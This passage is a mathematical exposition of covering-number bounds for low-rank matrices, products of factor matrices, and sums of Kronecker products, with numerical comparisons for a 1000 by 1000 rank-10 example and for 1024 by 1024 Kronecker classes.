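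1. The squares of the singular values add up to 1, so $\Sigma$ lies in an $r$-dimensional Euclidean unit ball. By the volume argument, the possible $\Sigma$ have an $\varepsilon/3$-net of at most $(9/\varepsilon)^r$ points.
2. Measure an $n_1 \times r$ matrix by the length of its longest column, written $\|\cdot\|_{1,2}$. Every possible $U$ has norm exactly 1, so it lies in the unit ball of this norm, which has $n_1 r$ dimensions. The volume argument works for any norm and gives an $\varepsilon/3$-net of at most $(9/\varepsilon)^{n_1 r}$ points. The same reasoning gives at most $(9/\varepsilon)^{n_2 r}$ points for $V$.
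3. Form every product $\bar U \bar\Sigma \bar V^{\top}$ of points from the three nets. Multiplying the three counts adds their exponents, which gives the exponent in the lemma.

It remains to show that every $X$ in $S_r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one of these products. Take the nearest point to each factor and change one factor at a time:

$$X - \bar X = (U-\bar U)\Sigma V^{\top} + \bar U(\Sigma-\bar\Sigma)V^{\top} + \bar U\bar\Sigma(V-\bar V)^{\top}.$$

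Multiplying by $\bar U$ on the left or by $V^{\top}$ on the right does not change the Frobenius norm, because both matrices $\bar U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns. The middle term therefore has norm $\|\Sigma-\bar\Sigma\|_F \le \varepsilon/3$. For the term containing $U - \bar U$, let $u_i$ and $\bar u_i$ be the columns of $U$ and $\bar U$. Then

$$\|(U-\bar U)\Sigma\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i^2\,\|u_i-\bar u_i\|^2 \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\sum_{i=1}^{r}s_i^2 = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2.$$

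The term containing $V - \bar V$ satisfies the same bound, with $\bar\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma$. The total error is at most $\varepsilon$.

### The norm for the factors and the split of the error

The largest-column norm suits this proof because each column's error is multiplied by one singular value, and the squared singular values add up to 1. Accuracy in every column is therefore enough, whatever the rank. A matrix with $r$ orthonormal columns has Frobenius norm $\sqrt r$, so covering the factors in that norm would mean covering a ball of radius $\sqrt r$. The count for $U$ would rise to $(9\sqrt r/\varepsilon)^{n_1 r}$. For two 1000 by 10 factors, this would add about 23,000 to an entropy of 90,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

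The spectral norm could replace the largest-column norm. Orthonormal factors have spectral norm 1, and $\|(U-\bar U)\Sigma\|_F$ is at most $\|U-\bar U\|\,\|\Sigma\|_F$, so both the count and the error bound stay the same.

The constant 9 is the product of two 3s, one from the volume bound $3/\varepsilon$ and one from splitting the error into thirds. Both can be improved slightly. The volume argument gives the tighter bound $1 + 2/\varepsilon$, which Ge and Xu (2025) keep in *On the Performance of Amplitude-Based Models for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*. Using it turns $9/\varepsilon$ into $1 + 6/\varepsilon$. The best split of the error gives each factor a share of $\varepsilon$ proportional to its number of entries. Since $\Sigma$ has only $r$ entries, a much finer net for it adds little to the count and leaves nearly half of the error for each of the other two factors. In the 1000 by 1000 example,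 either change lowers the entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from 90,000 to about 82,000. A bound on the generalisation gap depends on the square root of the entropy, so that bound falls by less than 5%.

### Matrices with other norm limits

Classes of weight matrices usually have an upper limit on the norm, $\|X\|_F \le \rho$, and not a fixed value. For $\rho = 1$ the proof needs no change. The singular values may then lie anywhere in the unit ball, and each of the three errors is still at most $\varepsilon/3$. For any other $\rho$, take an $(\varepsilon/\rho)$-net of the unit-norm class and multiply all its points by $\rho$. The entropy is then at most

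$$(n_1+n_2+1)\,r\,\ln\frac{9\rho}{\varepsilon} \qquad (0<\varepsilon\le\rho).$$

The limit $\rho$ appears only inside the logarithm, but the number of parameters multiplies that logarithm. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 in the 1000 by 1000 example adds about 46,100 to the bound on the log covering number.

Zhang and Saab (2026), in *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA*, a study of compressing weights to low precision, prove a similar bound differently. They write each matrix as a scalar between 0 and $\rho$ times a matrix of norm 1, apply the published lemma to the norm-1 matrices, and cover the interval of scalars separately. This gives at most $(10\rho/\varepsilon)^{r(n_1+n_2+1)+1}$ points. For the example with $\rho = 1$, the resulting entropy bound is about 2% larger, but the method works for any set of unit-norm matrices with a known net.

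Bounds for deep networks more often limit the spectral norm. If $\|X\| \le s$ and the rank is at most $r$, then $\|X\|_F \le s\sqrt r$. Setting $\rho = s\sqrt r$ gives an entropy of at most $(n_1+n_2+1)\,r\ln(9s\sqrt r/\varepsilon)$. With $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 113,100 for the example.

The factor $\sqrt r$ comes from bounding one norm and measuring distance in another. A proof that only needs accuracy in spectral norm, such as the one for a single linear layer, can avoid this factor by covering $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ all in spectral norm. After division by $s$, each lies in a unit ball of that norm, and each of the three errors is at most $\varepsilon/3$ of the total scale. The entropy is then again $(n_1+n_2+1)\,r\ln(9s/\varepsilon)$, which is 90,000 in the example.

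### A product of two bounded factors

In practice a low-rank layer usually stores two factors, $X = UV^{\top}$, with no orthonormality and no separate $\Sigma$. Covering these factors directly requires a limit on both. A limit on $X$ alone allows arbitrarily large factors, since multiplying $U$ by 1,000 and dividing $V$ by 1,000 leaves $X$ unchanged, and no finite net covers an unbounded set. Even with a net for $U$, the error $(U-\bar U)V^{\top}$ can be as large as $\|V\|$ times the error in $U$.

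Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, divide the scale equally. If $\|X\| \le s$, one can multiply the singular vectors on each side by the square roots of the singular values, which gives two factors of spectral norm at most $\sqrt s$. Then

$$\|UV^{\top}-\bar U\bar V^{\top}\|_F \le \sqrt s\,\big(\|U-\bar U\|_F+\|V-\bar V\|_F\big),$$

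so covering each factor to accuracy $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt s)$ is enough. Their entropy bound is

$$(n_1+n_2)\,r\,\ln\!\left(\frac{8s\sqrt r}{\varepsilon}+1\right).$$

In the example with $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 110,700, slightly less than the 113,100 from the SVD. Because the difference is small here, the choice between the two descriptions can depend on which limits a later step of the proof needs.

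An unequal division works better for a Frobenius limit. Let $U$ have orthonormal columns and let $V$ absorb the singular values, so that $\|V\|_F = \|X\|_F \le 1$. Cover $U$ in spectral norm and $V$ in Frobenius norm, each to accuracy $\varepsilon/2$. Both lie in unit balls, and changing one factor at a time produces only two errors:

$$\|(U-\bar U)V^{\top}\|_F + \|\bar U(V-\bar V)^{\top}\|_F \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

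The net has at most $(6/\varepsilon)^{(n_1+n_2)r}$ points, fewer than in the lemma of Candès and Plan.

### Products of several matrices

The same method covers a product of any number of factors, such as the single matrix that a deep linear network computes. Let $A = W_1W_2\cdots W_K$ with $\|W_k\| \le s_k$, and let $\bar A$ be the product of the corresponding net points, which satisfy the same limits. Replacing one factor at a time gives the telescoping sum

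$$A-\bar A=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar W_1\cdots\bar W_{k-1}\,(W_k-\bar W_k)\,W_{k+1}\cdots W_K,$$

and therefore

$$\|A-\bar A\|\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j\ne k}s_j\Big)\|W_k-\bar W_k\|.$$

An error in one factor is thus multiplied by the norms of all the others. Write $S = s_1s_2\cdots s_K$. If each term may contribute $\varepsilon/K$, then factor $k$ needs accuracy $\varepsilon s_k/(KS)$. Its norm is at most $s_k$, so the volume bound is $(3KS/\varepsilon)^{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is its number of entries. With $D = d_1 + \dots + d_K$, the entropy of the set of products in spectral norm is at most

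$$D\,\ln\frac{3KS}{\varepsilon} \qquad (0<\varepsilon\le S).$$

The bound depends on the individual limits only through their product $S$. The constants 9 and 6 above are the values of $3K$ for $K=3$ and $K=2$ factors. For accuracy in Frobenius norm, the telescoping sum still holds with $\|W_k-\bar W_k\|_F$ in place of the spectral norm, but the radius of the ball for each factor is multiplied by the square root of that factor's largest possible rank.

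The bound depends on $S$ even when the norm of the product $A$ is much smaller. Suppose two factors, of sizes 1000 by 10 and 10 by 1000, each have spectral norm at most 10, while all the products of interest have norm at most 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound is about 174,000, compared with 81,900 when each factor has norm at most 1. For two factors, rewriting $A$ with balanced factors removes the excess. In a network with nonlinear functions between the layers, rewriting the layers this way generally changes the output, so the norms of the individual layers matter.

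### When the net must lie inside the class

For the single-net bound on the generalisation gap, the net may contain matrices outside the class, because Hoeffding's inequality does not require membership. Other arguments rely on properties of the net points themselves:

- The proof of Candès and Plan's lemma needs $\bar U$ to have orthonormal columns. Otherwise, multiplying by $\bar U$ could enlarge the errors in the other factors.
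- When Candès and Plan apply the lemma, they first show that random measurements nearly preserve the length of every net point. To extend this to any $X$ in the class, they use the fact that $X - \bar X$ has rank at most $2r$ and split it into two pieces of rank at most $r$. This requires $\bar X$ to have rank at most $r$.
- In a product or a deep network, the norms of net points multiply the errors from other layers. Sakai and Imaizumi's bound for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, contains the spectral norm of a matrix from the net. That matrix has to obey the same norm limit as the trained one.

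Replacing net points outside the class with members of the class doubles the radius, which adds about 13,900 to the entropy bound for 20,000 parameters. Sakai and Imaizumi use this replacement, which is why their bound contains $8s\sqrt r$ and not $4s\sqrt r$. The volume argument avoids it because the net points can all come from the class. The small balls around them still fit inside the same large ball, so the count does not change.

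### Lower bounds from packings

A better construction cannot reduce the exponent $(n_1+n_2+1)r$ by much, because the set of rank-$r$ matrices has dimension $r(n_1+n_2-r)$. The factors $U$ and $V$ together have $r(n_1+n_2)$ entries, but replacing $U$ by $UG$ and $V^{\top}$ by $G^{-1}V^{\top}$ gives the same matrix for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$, which removes $r^2$ dimensions. For 1000 by 1000 matrices of rank 10, the dimension is 19,900 and the exponent in the lemma is 20,010, which is 0.6% larger.

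Zhang and Kileel note that, as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the entropy of a smooth set of dimension $n$ must grow at least as fast as $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. A lower bound at a fixed radius such as 0.1 needs another argument, which usually uses a packing, a set of points that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. A ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ can contain at most one of these points, so any $\varepsilon/2$-net has at least as many points as the packing. Conversely, as in the volume argument, a packing to which no point can be added is itself an $\varepsilon$-net. Szarek's *Metric Entropy of Homogeneous Spaces* combines these facts into a chain of inequalities and concludes that covering and packing numbers are essentially interchangeable.

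A simple argument already comes within a constant factor of the right answer. Consider $d \times d$ matrices whose nonzero entries all lie in the first $r$ rows. They have rank at most $r$ and form a space of dimension $rd$, which Candès and Plan use to show that recovering rank-$r$ matrices takes at least that many measurements. By the volume argument, a net for the unit ball of this space needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^{rd}$ points. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$ this is $4^{rd}$, so there is a packing with at least

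$$e^{1.38\,rd}$$

matrices of rank at most $r$ and Frobenius norm at most 1, all more than 1/4 apart. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) states the same result with an unspecified constant in place of 1.38 and credits it to work by Szarek from 1982. For matrices with unequal sides $d_1$ and $d_2$, *Noisy matrix decomposition via convex relaxation* (2011) gives a packing of at least $\tfrac14\exp\big(r(d_1+d_2)/256\big)$ matrices of rank exactly $r$. The exponent has the right form, but the constant is small. For two sides of 1000 and rank 10, the exponent is only 78.

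Szarek's own theorem is about subspaces. Each $k$-dimensional subspace of $n$-dimensional space corresponds to one orthogonal projection, a matrix with $k$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Dividing the projections by $\sqrt k$ gives matrices of rank $k$ and Frobenius norm 1. For $k \le n/2$, the covering number of this set lies between

$$\left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k(n-k)} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k(n-k)},$$

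where $c$ and $C$ depend on neither $n$ nor $k$. Szarek first proved this in a note that had limited circulation, and Pajor, in *Metric Entropy of the Grassmann Manifold*, gives a shorter proof:

1. Fix a subspace $E$. Every subspace close to $E$ is the graph of a linear map from $E$ to the perpendicular space, and such a map has $k(n-k)$ entries.
2. Distances between subspaces near $E$ agree with distances between their maps up to constant factors. The neighbourhood of $E$ therefore has about the same covering numbers as a ball of dimension $k(n-k)$, and this one neighbourhood is enough for the lower bound.
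3. For the upper bound, a separate estimate shows that the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover all subspaces is at most exponential in $k(n-k)$.

*Subspace Perspective on Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) uses a local version of the theorem. Any small neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon_0$ around a given subspace contains at least $(1/(C\alpha))^{k(n-k)}$ subspaces separated by $\alpha\varepsilon_0$. Lower bounds on statistical error need this version because they require many candidates that are close enough together to be hard to distinguish using the data.

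The theorem on subspaces leads to a lower bound with the full dimension of the low-rank set. Suppose $r \le n_1/2$. Choose a column space from a packing of subspaces, which accounts for $r(n_1-r)$ dimensions. Then choose a right factor with $rn_2$ entries whose singular values are all of similar size. Two matrices with different column spaces are far apart, because their right factors do not shrink any direction much. Two matrices with the same column space are as far apart as their right factors. The exponents add up to

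$$r(n_1-r)+rn_2=r(n_1+n_2-r).$$

The upper and lower bounds therefore have essentially the same exponent and differ only in the constant inside the logarithm. Szarek's theorem does not give that constant explicitly, so numerical comparisons have to use the weaker argument with $r$ free rows.

### The count for a 1000 by 1000 matrix of rank 10

For matrices of Frobenius norm at most 1 and a net in Frobenius norm, the bounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are as follows.

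| Bound | Formula | Metric entropy at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from ten free rows | $10{,}000\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 23,000 |
| One orthonormal and one free factor | $20{,}000\ln(6/\varepsilon)$ | 81,900 |
| Candès and Plan | $20{,}010\ln(9/\varepsilon)$ | 90,000 |
| Zhang and Saab | $20{,}011\ln(10/\varepsilon)$ | 92,200 |
| Unrestricted matrices | $1{,}000{,}000\ln(3/\varepsilon)$ | 3,401,000 |

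Candès and Plan's bound implies that about 16 kilobytes are enough to specify any matrix in the class to within 0.1, compared with 613 kilobytes from the bound for unrestricted matrices. The entropy falls by less than the number of parameters (a factor of 38 rather than 50) because splitting the error among three matrix factors requires a finer net for each.

The general theorem of Zhang and Kileel gives at least 669,000 for the same class, mostly because it depends on the number of matrix entries. The SVD argument does not depend on that number, because it does not build a cover in the million-dimensional space of all matrices.

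The lemma's bound is loose at high rank because it counts $(n_1+n_2+1)r$ parameters without subtracting the $r^2$ redundant ones. At full rank, it counts twice as many parameters as the matrix has entries. For 1000 by 1000 matrices and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound for unrestricted matrices is smaller than the lemma's from rank 378 onwards.

At rank 10, the remaining uncertainty about the covering number has a limited effect on the generalisation bound. With 10 million training examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lemma of Candès and Plan gives a square-root term of 0.067 in the single-net bound. With the smallest possible Frobenius-norm net, this term would still be at least 0.034.

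## Covering Kronecker products and sums of them

Nets for two matrices $A$ and $B$ combine into a net for their Kronecker product $A \otimes B$, much as nets for $U$ and $V$ combine into one for $UV^{\top}$. The Kronecker case is simpler because the norm of $A \otimes B$ equals the product of the norms of $A$ and $B$, whereas the norm of an ordinary product can be far smaller. Sums of Kronecker products are harder to cover. With three or more factors per term, large terms can cancel, so a bound on the norm of the sum does not bound the norms of its terms.

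### One product

Let $A$ have $d_A$ entries and $B$ have $d_B$ entries, both with norm at most 1. The norm can be the spectral or the Frobenius norm. For any other pair $A'$, $B'$ in the same unit balls,

$$A\otimes B-A'\otimes B'=(A-A')\otimes B+A'\otimes(B-B').$$

Shakeri, Sarwate and Bajwa (2017), in *Identifiability of Kronecker-structured Dictionaries for Tensor Data*, prove this identity and extend it to any number of factors. Taking norms gives

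$$\|A\otimes B-A'\otimes B'\|\le\|A-A'\|\,\|B\|+\|A'\|\,\|B-B'\|\le\|A-A'\|+\|B-B'\|.$$

Covering each factor to accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ is therefore enough. By the volume argument, the two nets have at most $(6/\varepsilon)^{d_A}$ and $(6/\varepsilon)^{d_B}$ points, and the entropy of the set of products is at most

$$(d_A+d_B)\ln\frac{6}{\varepsilon}.$$

The dimension in this bound is the sum of the factor sizes, while the number of entries in $A \otimes B$ is their product. For two 32 by 32 factors and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $2{,}048\ln 60 \approx 8{,}400$, compared with about 3,570,000 for unrestricted 1024 by 1024 matrices. About 1.5 kilobytes are enough to specify any such product to within 0.1. Counting only points in the space of factors gave 6,970. The bound here is larger because the error is divided between two factors.

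The saving depends on the shapes of the factors. A 2 by 2 matrix and a 512 by 512 matrix also have a 1024 by 1024 Kronecker product, but together they have 262,148 entries.

Fixing $A$ with norm 1 and varying only $B$ gives a lower bound. The distance between $A \otimes B$ and $A \otimes B'$ equals $\|B-B'\|$, so the class contains an isometric copy of a 1,024-dimensional unit ball. The entropy of the class at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is therefore at least $1{,}024\ln 10 \approx 2{,}360$. At very small $\varepsilon$, the upper bound has almost the right exponent, since the set of products has dimension 2,047, one less than the total number of entries in $A$ and $B$.

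A norm bound on $A\otimes B$ is enough to control both factors, because if $\|A\otimes B\|\le\rho$, we can rescale the factors so that $A$ has norm 1 and $B$ has norm at most $\rho$. The entropy is then at most $(d_A+d_B)\ln(6\rho/\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon\le\rho$.

The choice of norm matters more here than for low-rank matrices. With spectral norm 1, a Kronecker product of two 32 by 32 matrices can have Frobenius norm 32, while a matrix of rank 10 can have at most about 3.2. Limiting the spectral norm but measuring distance in Frobenius norm raises the entropy bound from 8,400 to about 15,500. Using the spectral norm for both the limit and the distance avoids this increase, and accuracy in spectral norm is enough for a linear layer whose inputs have length at most 1.

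For such a layer, with spectral norm at most 1, the single-net bound on the generalisation gap is 0.38 at 50,000 training examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, although the matrix has 21 times as many entries as there are examples. The bound for 1000 by 1000 matrices of rank 10 was vacuous at that sample size. The error can still be large when the gap is small, because a single Kronecker product may fit the training data badly.

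### More factors, and factors of low rank

For $K$ factors, Shakeri and colleagues write the difference between two products as a sum of $K$ terms, each containing the error in one factor. If all the factors have norm at most 1, covering each to accuracy $\varepsilon/K$ gives an entropy of at most

$$(d_1+d_2+\dots+d_K)\ln\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Factors of a 1024 by 1024 matrix | Entries in the factors | Entropy bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
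|---|---|---|
| Two of size 32 by 32 | 2,048 | 8,400 |
| One 16 by 16 and two 8 by 8 | 384 | 1,730 |
| Five of size 4 by 4 | 80 | 400 |
| Ten of size 2 by 2 | 40 | 230 |

The parameter count in this bound appeared earlier in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013), which bounds the covering number of $K$-fold Kronecker products with unit-length columns by $(3/\varepsilon)^{d_1+\dots+d_K}$. The paper measures a matrix by the length of its longest column, which is also multiplicative under Kronecker products. Its constant is 3 for any number of factors, while splitting the error evenly among the factors gives $3K$. The table uses $3K$.

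If the factors themselves have low rank, the nets for low-rank matrices replace the nets for whole factors. A $32\times 32$ matrix of rank $k$ and Frobenius norm at most 1 has a $\delta$-net of at most $(6/\delta)^{64k}$ points, by the construction with one orthonormal and one free factor. Setting $\delta=\varepsilon/2$ for both $A$ and $B$ gives an entropy of at most

$$128\,k\,\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}.$$

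At $k=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is about 2,450. The products have rank at most 16, and the bound for arbitrary 1024 by 1024 matrices of rank 16 is about 134,000. Once $k$ reaches 14, still well below full rank, the bound exceeds the 8,400 for unrestricted factors, because the low-rank description uses more numbers than it needs and divides the error into four parts.

### Sums of products with a separate net for each term

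Most matrices are not close to a single Kronecker product. A larger class consists of the sums

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{r}A_k\otimes B_k$$

with factors of fixed shapes, which are the matrices of separation rank at most $r$. Ghassemi, Shakeri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Separable Dictionaries for Tensor Data*, illustrate the difference with patterns learned from a standard test photograph. With one Kronecker product, the patterns are mostly horizontal and vertical, so they reproduce diagonal textures poorly. Pronounced diagonal patterns appear as the separation rank rises to 4 and then to 256.

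The direct way to cover the class is to cover each term to accuracy $\varepsilon/r$ and add the net points. If every term has norm at most $c$, Ghassemi and colleagues obtain at most

$$\left(\frac{3rc}{\varepsilon}\right)^{r(d_1+\dots+d_K)}$$

points in the largest-column norm, starting from the constant 3 for a single product. With the constant $3K$, the expression in brackets becomes $3Krc/\varepsilon$. This argument works in any norm that multiplies, including the spectral norm. It needs the limit $c$ on every term, and a limit on $W$ does not automatically supply one, since $A\otimes B$ and $-A\otimes B$ can both be enormous and add up to zero.

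### Rearranging a sum of two-factor products

With two factors per term, the low-rank lemma gives a net without any separate limit on the terms. Cut $W$ into blocks of the size of $B$. Write the entries of each block out as one row, column by column, and stack these rows in the order in which the corresponding entries of $A$ appear when written out in the same way. Applying this to the 4 by 4 product used earlier to illustrate the Kronecker product gives

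$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 & 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each block of $A\otimes B$ is a multiple of $B$, so every row of the rearranged matrix is a multiple of the same vector. The rearranged matrix is therefore a column vector containing the entries of $A$ times a row vector containing those of $B$, and it has rank one even when $A\otimes B$ has full rank.

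Rearranging a sum means rearranging each term, so $W$ has separation rank at most $r$ exactly when its rearranged matrix has rank at most $r$. The entries only change places, which leaves the Frobenius norm and all Frobenius distances unchanged. A net for one set therefore becomes a net for the other. The rearranged matrices have sides $d_A$ and $d_B$, and Candès and Plan's lemma gives the bound

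$$r\,(d_A+d_B+1)\ln\frac{9}{\varepsilon}$$

for sums of Frobenius norm at most 1. Ghassemi and colleagues prove the covering bound for norm exactly 1 in this way.

For one Kronecker product of two 32 by 32 factors, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 9,200, slightly more than the 8,400 from the direct net. The alternative net for low-rank matrices, with one orthonormal and one free factor, also gives 8,400.

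For sums, the rearrangement has a clear advantage over separate nets. The table compares the two for 32 by 32 factors, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and with $\|W\|_F\le 1$. The singular value decomposition of the rearranged matrix gives $W$ as a sum of terms that each have norm at most 1, so the separate nets can use $c=1$.

| Separation rank $r$ | Separate nets, $2{,}048\,r\ln(6r/\varepsilon)$ | Rearrangement, $2{,}049\,r\ln(9/\varepsilon)$ |
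|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,400 | 9,200 |
| 4 | 44,900 | 36,900 |
| 16 | 225,000 | 148,000 |
| 64 | 1,080,000 | 590,000 |

The bound for separate nets contains $r$ inside the logarithm because, in the worst case, all $r$ errors point in the same direction. In the rearranged matrix, the terms are orthogonal and their squared norms sum to at most 1. For $r \ge 387$, even the rearranged bound exceeds the bound for unrestricted matrices.

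The rearranged net is also better when the net must lie inside the class, because its points have Frobenius norm at most 1 and separation rank at most $r$. A sum of points from separate nets also has separation rank at most $r$, but its norm can be as large as $1+\varepsilon$.

### What the rearrangement does to the spectral norm

The rearrangement can change the spectral norm. The 1024 by 1024 identity matrix is a Kronecker product of two identity matrices and has spectral norm 1. Its rearranged matrix has rank one and Frobenius norm 32, so its spectral norm is also 32. The inverse rearrangement reduces the spectral norm from 32 to 1.

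A Frobenius net is still accurate in spectral norm, but the bound gets larger when the class limits only the spectral norm of $W$. A matrix with $\|W\|\le 1$ can have Frobenius norm 32, so the constant 9 in the rearranged bound becomes 288. For a single Kronecker product, this raises the bound from 9,200 to about 16,300, almost twice the 8,400 that the direct net gives in spectral norm.

For small sums, a combination of the two methods works better. Use the rearrangement only to choose the terms, and cover them separately in spectral norm. Let $W=\sum_k\sigma_kA_k\otimes B_k$ be the decomposition that comes from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the rearranged matrix, with $\|A_k\|_F=\|B_k\|_F=1$. Adding the blocks of $W$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $A_k$, gives $\sigma_kB_k$. The spectral norm of that sum is at most $\|W\|$ times the sum of the singular values of $A_k$. Multiplying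 by $\|A_k\|$ and taking the worst case over 32 by 32 matrices of Frobenius norm 1 gives

$$\|\sigma_kA_k\otimes B_k\|\le\frac{1+\sqrt{32}}{2}\,\|W\|\approx 3.33\,\|W\|.$$

We can therefore take $c=3.33$ for separate nets when $\|W\|\le 1$. At $r=4$, their entropy bound is about 54,700, compared with 65,300 from the rearrangement and conversion to Frobenius norm. Separate nets give the smaller bound for up to 14 terms.

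A related loss occurs in the largest-column norm. For sums of two-factor products with $p$ unit-length columns, Ghassemi and colleagues scale the Frobenius class up by $p$ and obtain the constant $9p$. A matrix with $p$ unit-length columns has Frobenius norm $\sqrt p$, so $9\sqrt p$ is enough. With $p=1{,}024$, $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this smaller constant reduces the bound from 23,400 to 16,300.

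### Three or more factors: terms that grow and cancel

A Kronecker product of $K$ matrices rearranges into a rank-one tensor, an array with $K$ indices in which each entry is the product of one entry from each matrix. A sum of $r$ such products rearranges into a tensor of rank at most $r$. Ghassemi and colleagues describe the rearrangement as a search through nested tiles, first for the large block containing an entry, then for the smaller block within it, and so on, where each step gives one index. The rearrangement again preserves Frobenius distances, but tensors with three or more indices have no singular value decomposition that splits them into perpendicular rank-one terms.

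One consequence is that a limit on the sum no longer provides a limit on the terms. The example of Ghassemi and colleagues is the sequence

$$D_t=t\Big(A_1+\tfrac1tB_1\Big)\otimes\Big(A_2+\tfrac1tB_2\Big)\otimes\Big(A_3+\tfrac1tB_3\Big)-t\,A_1\otimes A_2\otimes A_3.$$

Every $D_t$ is a sum of two products. Multiplying out the brackets cancels the term of size $t$, and as $t$ grows the remainder approaches

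$$A_1\otimes A_2\otimes B_3+A_1\otimes B_2\otimes A_3+B_1\otimes A_2\otimes A_3.$$

If each pair $A_i$, $B_i$ is linearly independent, this limit has separation rank 3, so the set of matrices with separation rank at most 2 is not closed. Suppose all the $A_i$ and $B_i$ have Frobenius norm 1 and each $A_i$ is perpendicular to its $B_i$. At $t=1{,}000$, the two terms each have norm about 1,000 and nearly cancel. Their sum has norm 1.73 and lies within 0.002 of the limit.

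The set is not closed when $K\ge3$ and $r\ge2$, provided the factors are large enough. Ghassemi and colleagues use results on tensors to show that whenever a sequence in the set converges to a point outside it, at least two terms grow without bound. They consider two remedies: adding the missing limit points to the set, or imposing the bound $c$ on every term, which also makes the set closed. The sets of single products ($r=1$) and of sums of two-factor products ($K=2$) are closed without either remedy.

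Any bounded set of matrices has a finite covering number, even if the set is not closed, and adding its limit points leaves that number unchanged when the balls are closed. The difficulty arises only with nets built from the factors, because the factors can be arbitrarily large here.

Computing the separation rank is also hard for three or more factors, because it is equivalent to computing the rank of a tensor, which is NP-hard. For two factors, a singular value decomposition is enough. A generalisation bound needs only an upper bound on the separation rank. If a trained layer stores $r$ products, its separation rank is at most $r$, so the bound for that class applies.

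### Zhang and Kileel's theorem for polynomial images

Zhang and Kileel avoid limits on the terms by covering the set of matrices without covering the factors. Their theorem needs two numbers that describe a set $V$ in $M$-dimensional space. The first is its dimension $n$: almost every flat subspace defined by more than $n$ independent linear equations misses $V$. The second is a number $q$ such that almost every flat subspace defined by at most $n$ such equations meets $V$ in at most $q$ connected pieces. If $V$ fits into a cube of side $2t$, then for every $\varepsilon$ up to the diameter of $V$,

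$$\ln\mathcal N(V,\varepsilon)\le n\ln\frac{2tnM^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}+\ln(2q).$$

The proof cuts the set into slices:

1. Cut the cube with a grid of planes, so fine that each cell has a small diameter.
2. Some pieces of $V$ lie inside a cell and touch no plane. There are at most $q$ of them, and one ball covers each.
3. Every other piece lies close to a point where $V$ meets a plane, so a net for the slices of $V$ on the planes, with slightly larger balls, also covers these pieces.
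4. Each slice has one dimension fewer than $V$. Repeating the argument $n$ times leaves at most $q$ points in each slice, which need no further covering.

The factors never enter the construction. Two huge terms that cancel are harmless, because only their sum is a point of $V$.

For Kronecker sums, the entries of $W$ are polynomials of degree $K$ in the $n=r(d_1+\dots+d_K)$ entries of the factors. Zhang and Kileel bound $q$ using a classical theorem of Petrovskii, Oleinik, Milnor and Thom. The theorem limits the number of connected pieces in the solution set of a system of polynomial equations, and its bound depends on the number of variables and the largest degree but not on the number of equations. This gives $q=(4K)^{n+1}$ for the part of a degree-$K$ polynomial image inside a ball.

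For a single Kronecker product of two 32 by 32 matrices, $n=2{,}048$, $M=1{,}048{,}576$, $K=2$ and $t=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's bound is about 68,600, eight times the direct bound. Most of the excess comes from the factor $M^{3/2}$, which contributes about 42,600.

This general bound is also large where unbounded terms are a problem. Consider sums of four products, each with one 16 by 16 and two 8 by 8 factors, where the sum has Frobenius norm at most 1. The theorem gives about 51,600. Separate nets give $1{,}536\ln(36c/\varepsilon)$, which is about 9,000 at $c=1$ and stays below 51,600 until $c$ reaches about $10^{12}$. A post hoc bound with a grid of values for $c$ would therefore be smaller for any plausible trained layer.

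Zhang and Kileel also prove a sharper bound, with unspecified constants, for tensors of small rank. They collect the factors for position $i$ as the columns of a $d_i\times r$ matrix and write this matrix as the product of a matrix $U_i$ with orthonormal columns and an $r\times r$ matrix. The $r\times r$ matrices combine into a core tensor with $r^K$ entries and the same norm as $W$. They cover the column spaces of the $U_i$ and apply the general theorem only to the core, so the bound no longer depends on the large number $M$.

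For small $r$ there is a simpler version with explicit constants, which treats the core as an arbitrary tensor in a unit ball. Dividing the error equally among the core and the $K$ matrices $U_i$ gives an entropy of at most

$$\big(r(d_1+\dots+d_K)+r^K\big)\ln\frac{3(K+1)}{\varepsilon},$$

provided $r$ is no larger than any $d_i$. In the example with four terms, the core adds 64 numbers to the 1,536 in the factors, and the bound is about 7,700. This is less than separate nets give at $c=1$, and it needs no limit on the terms. It also covers the missing limit points, because each of them has a core of the same size.

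### The 1024 by 1024 example

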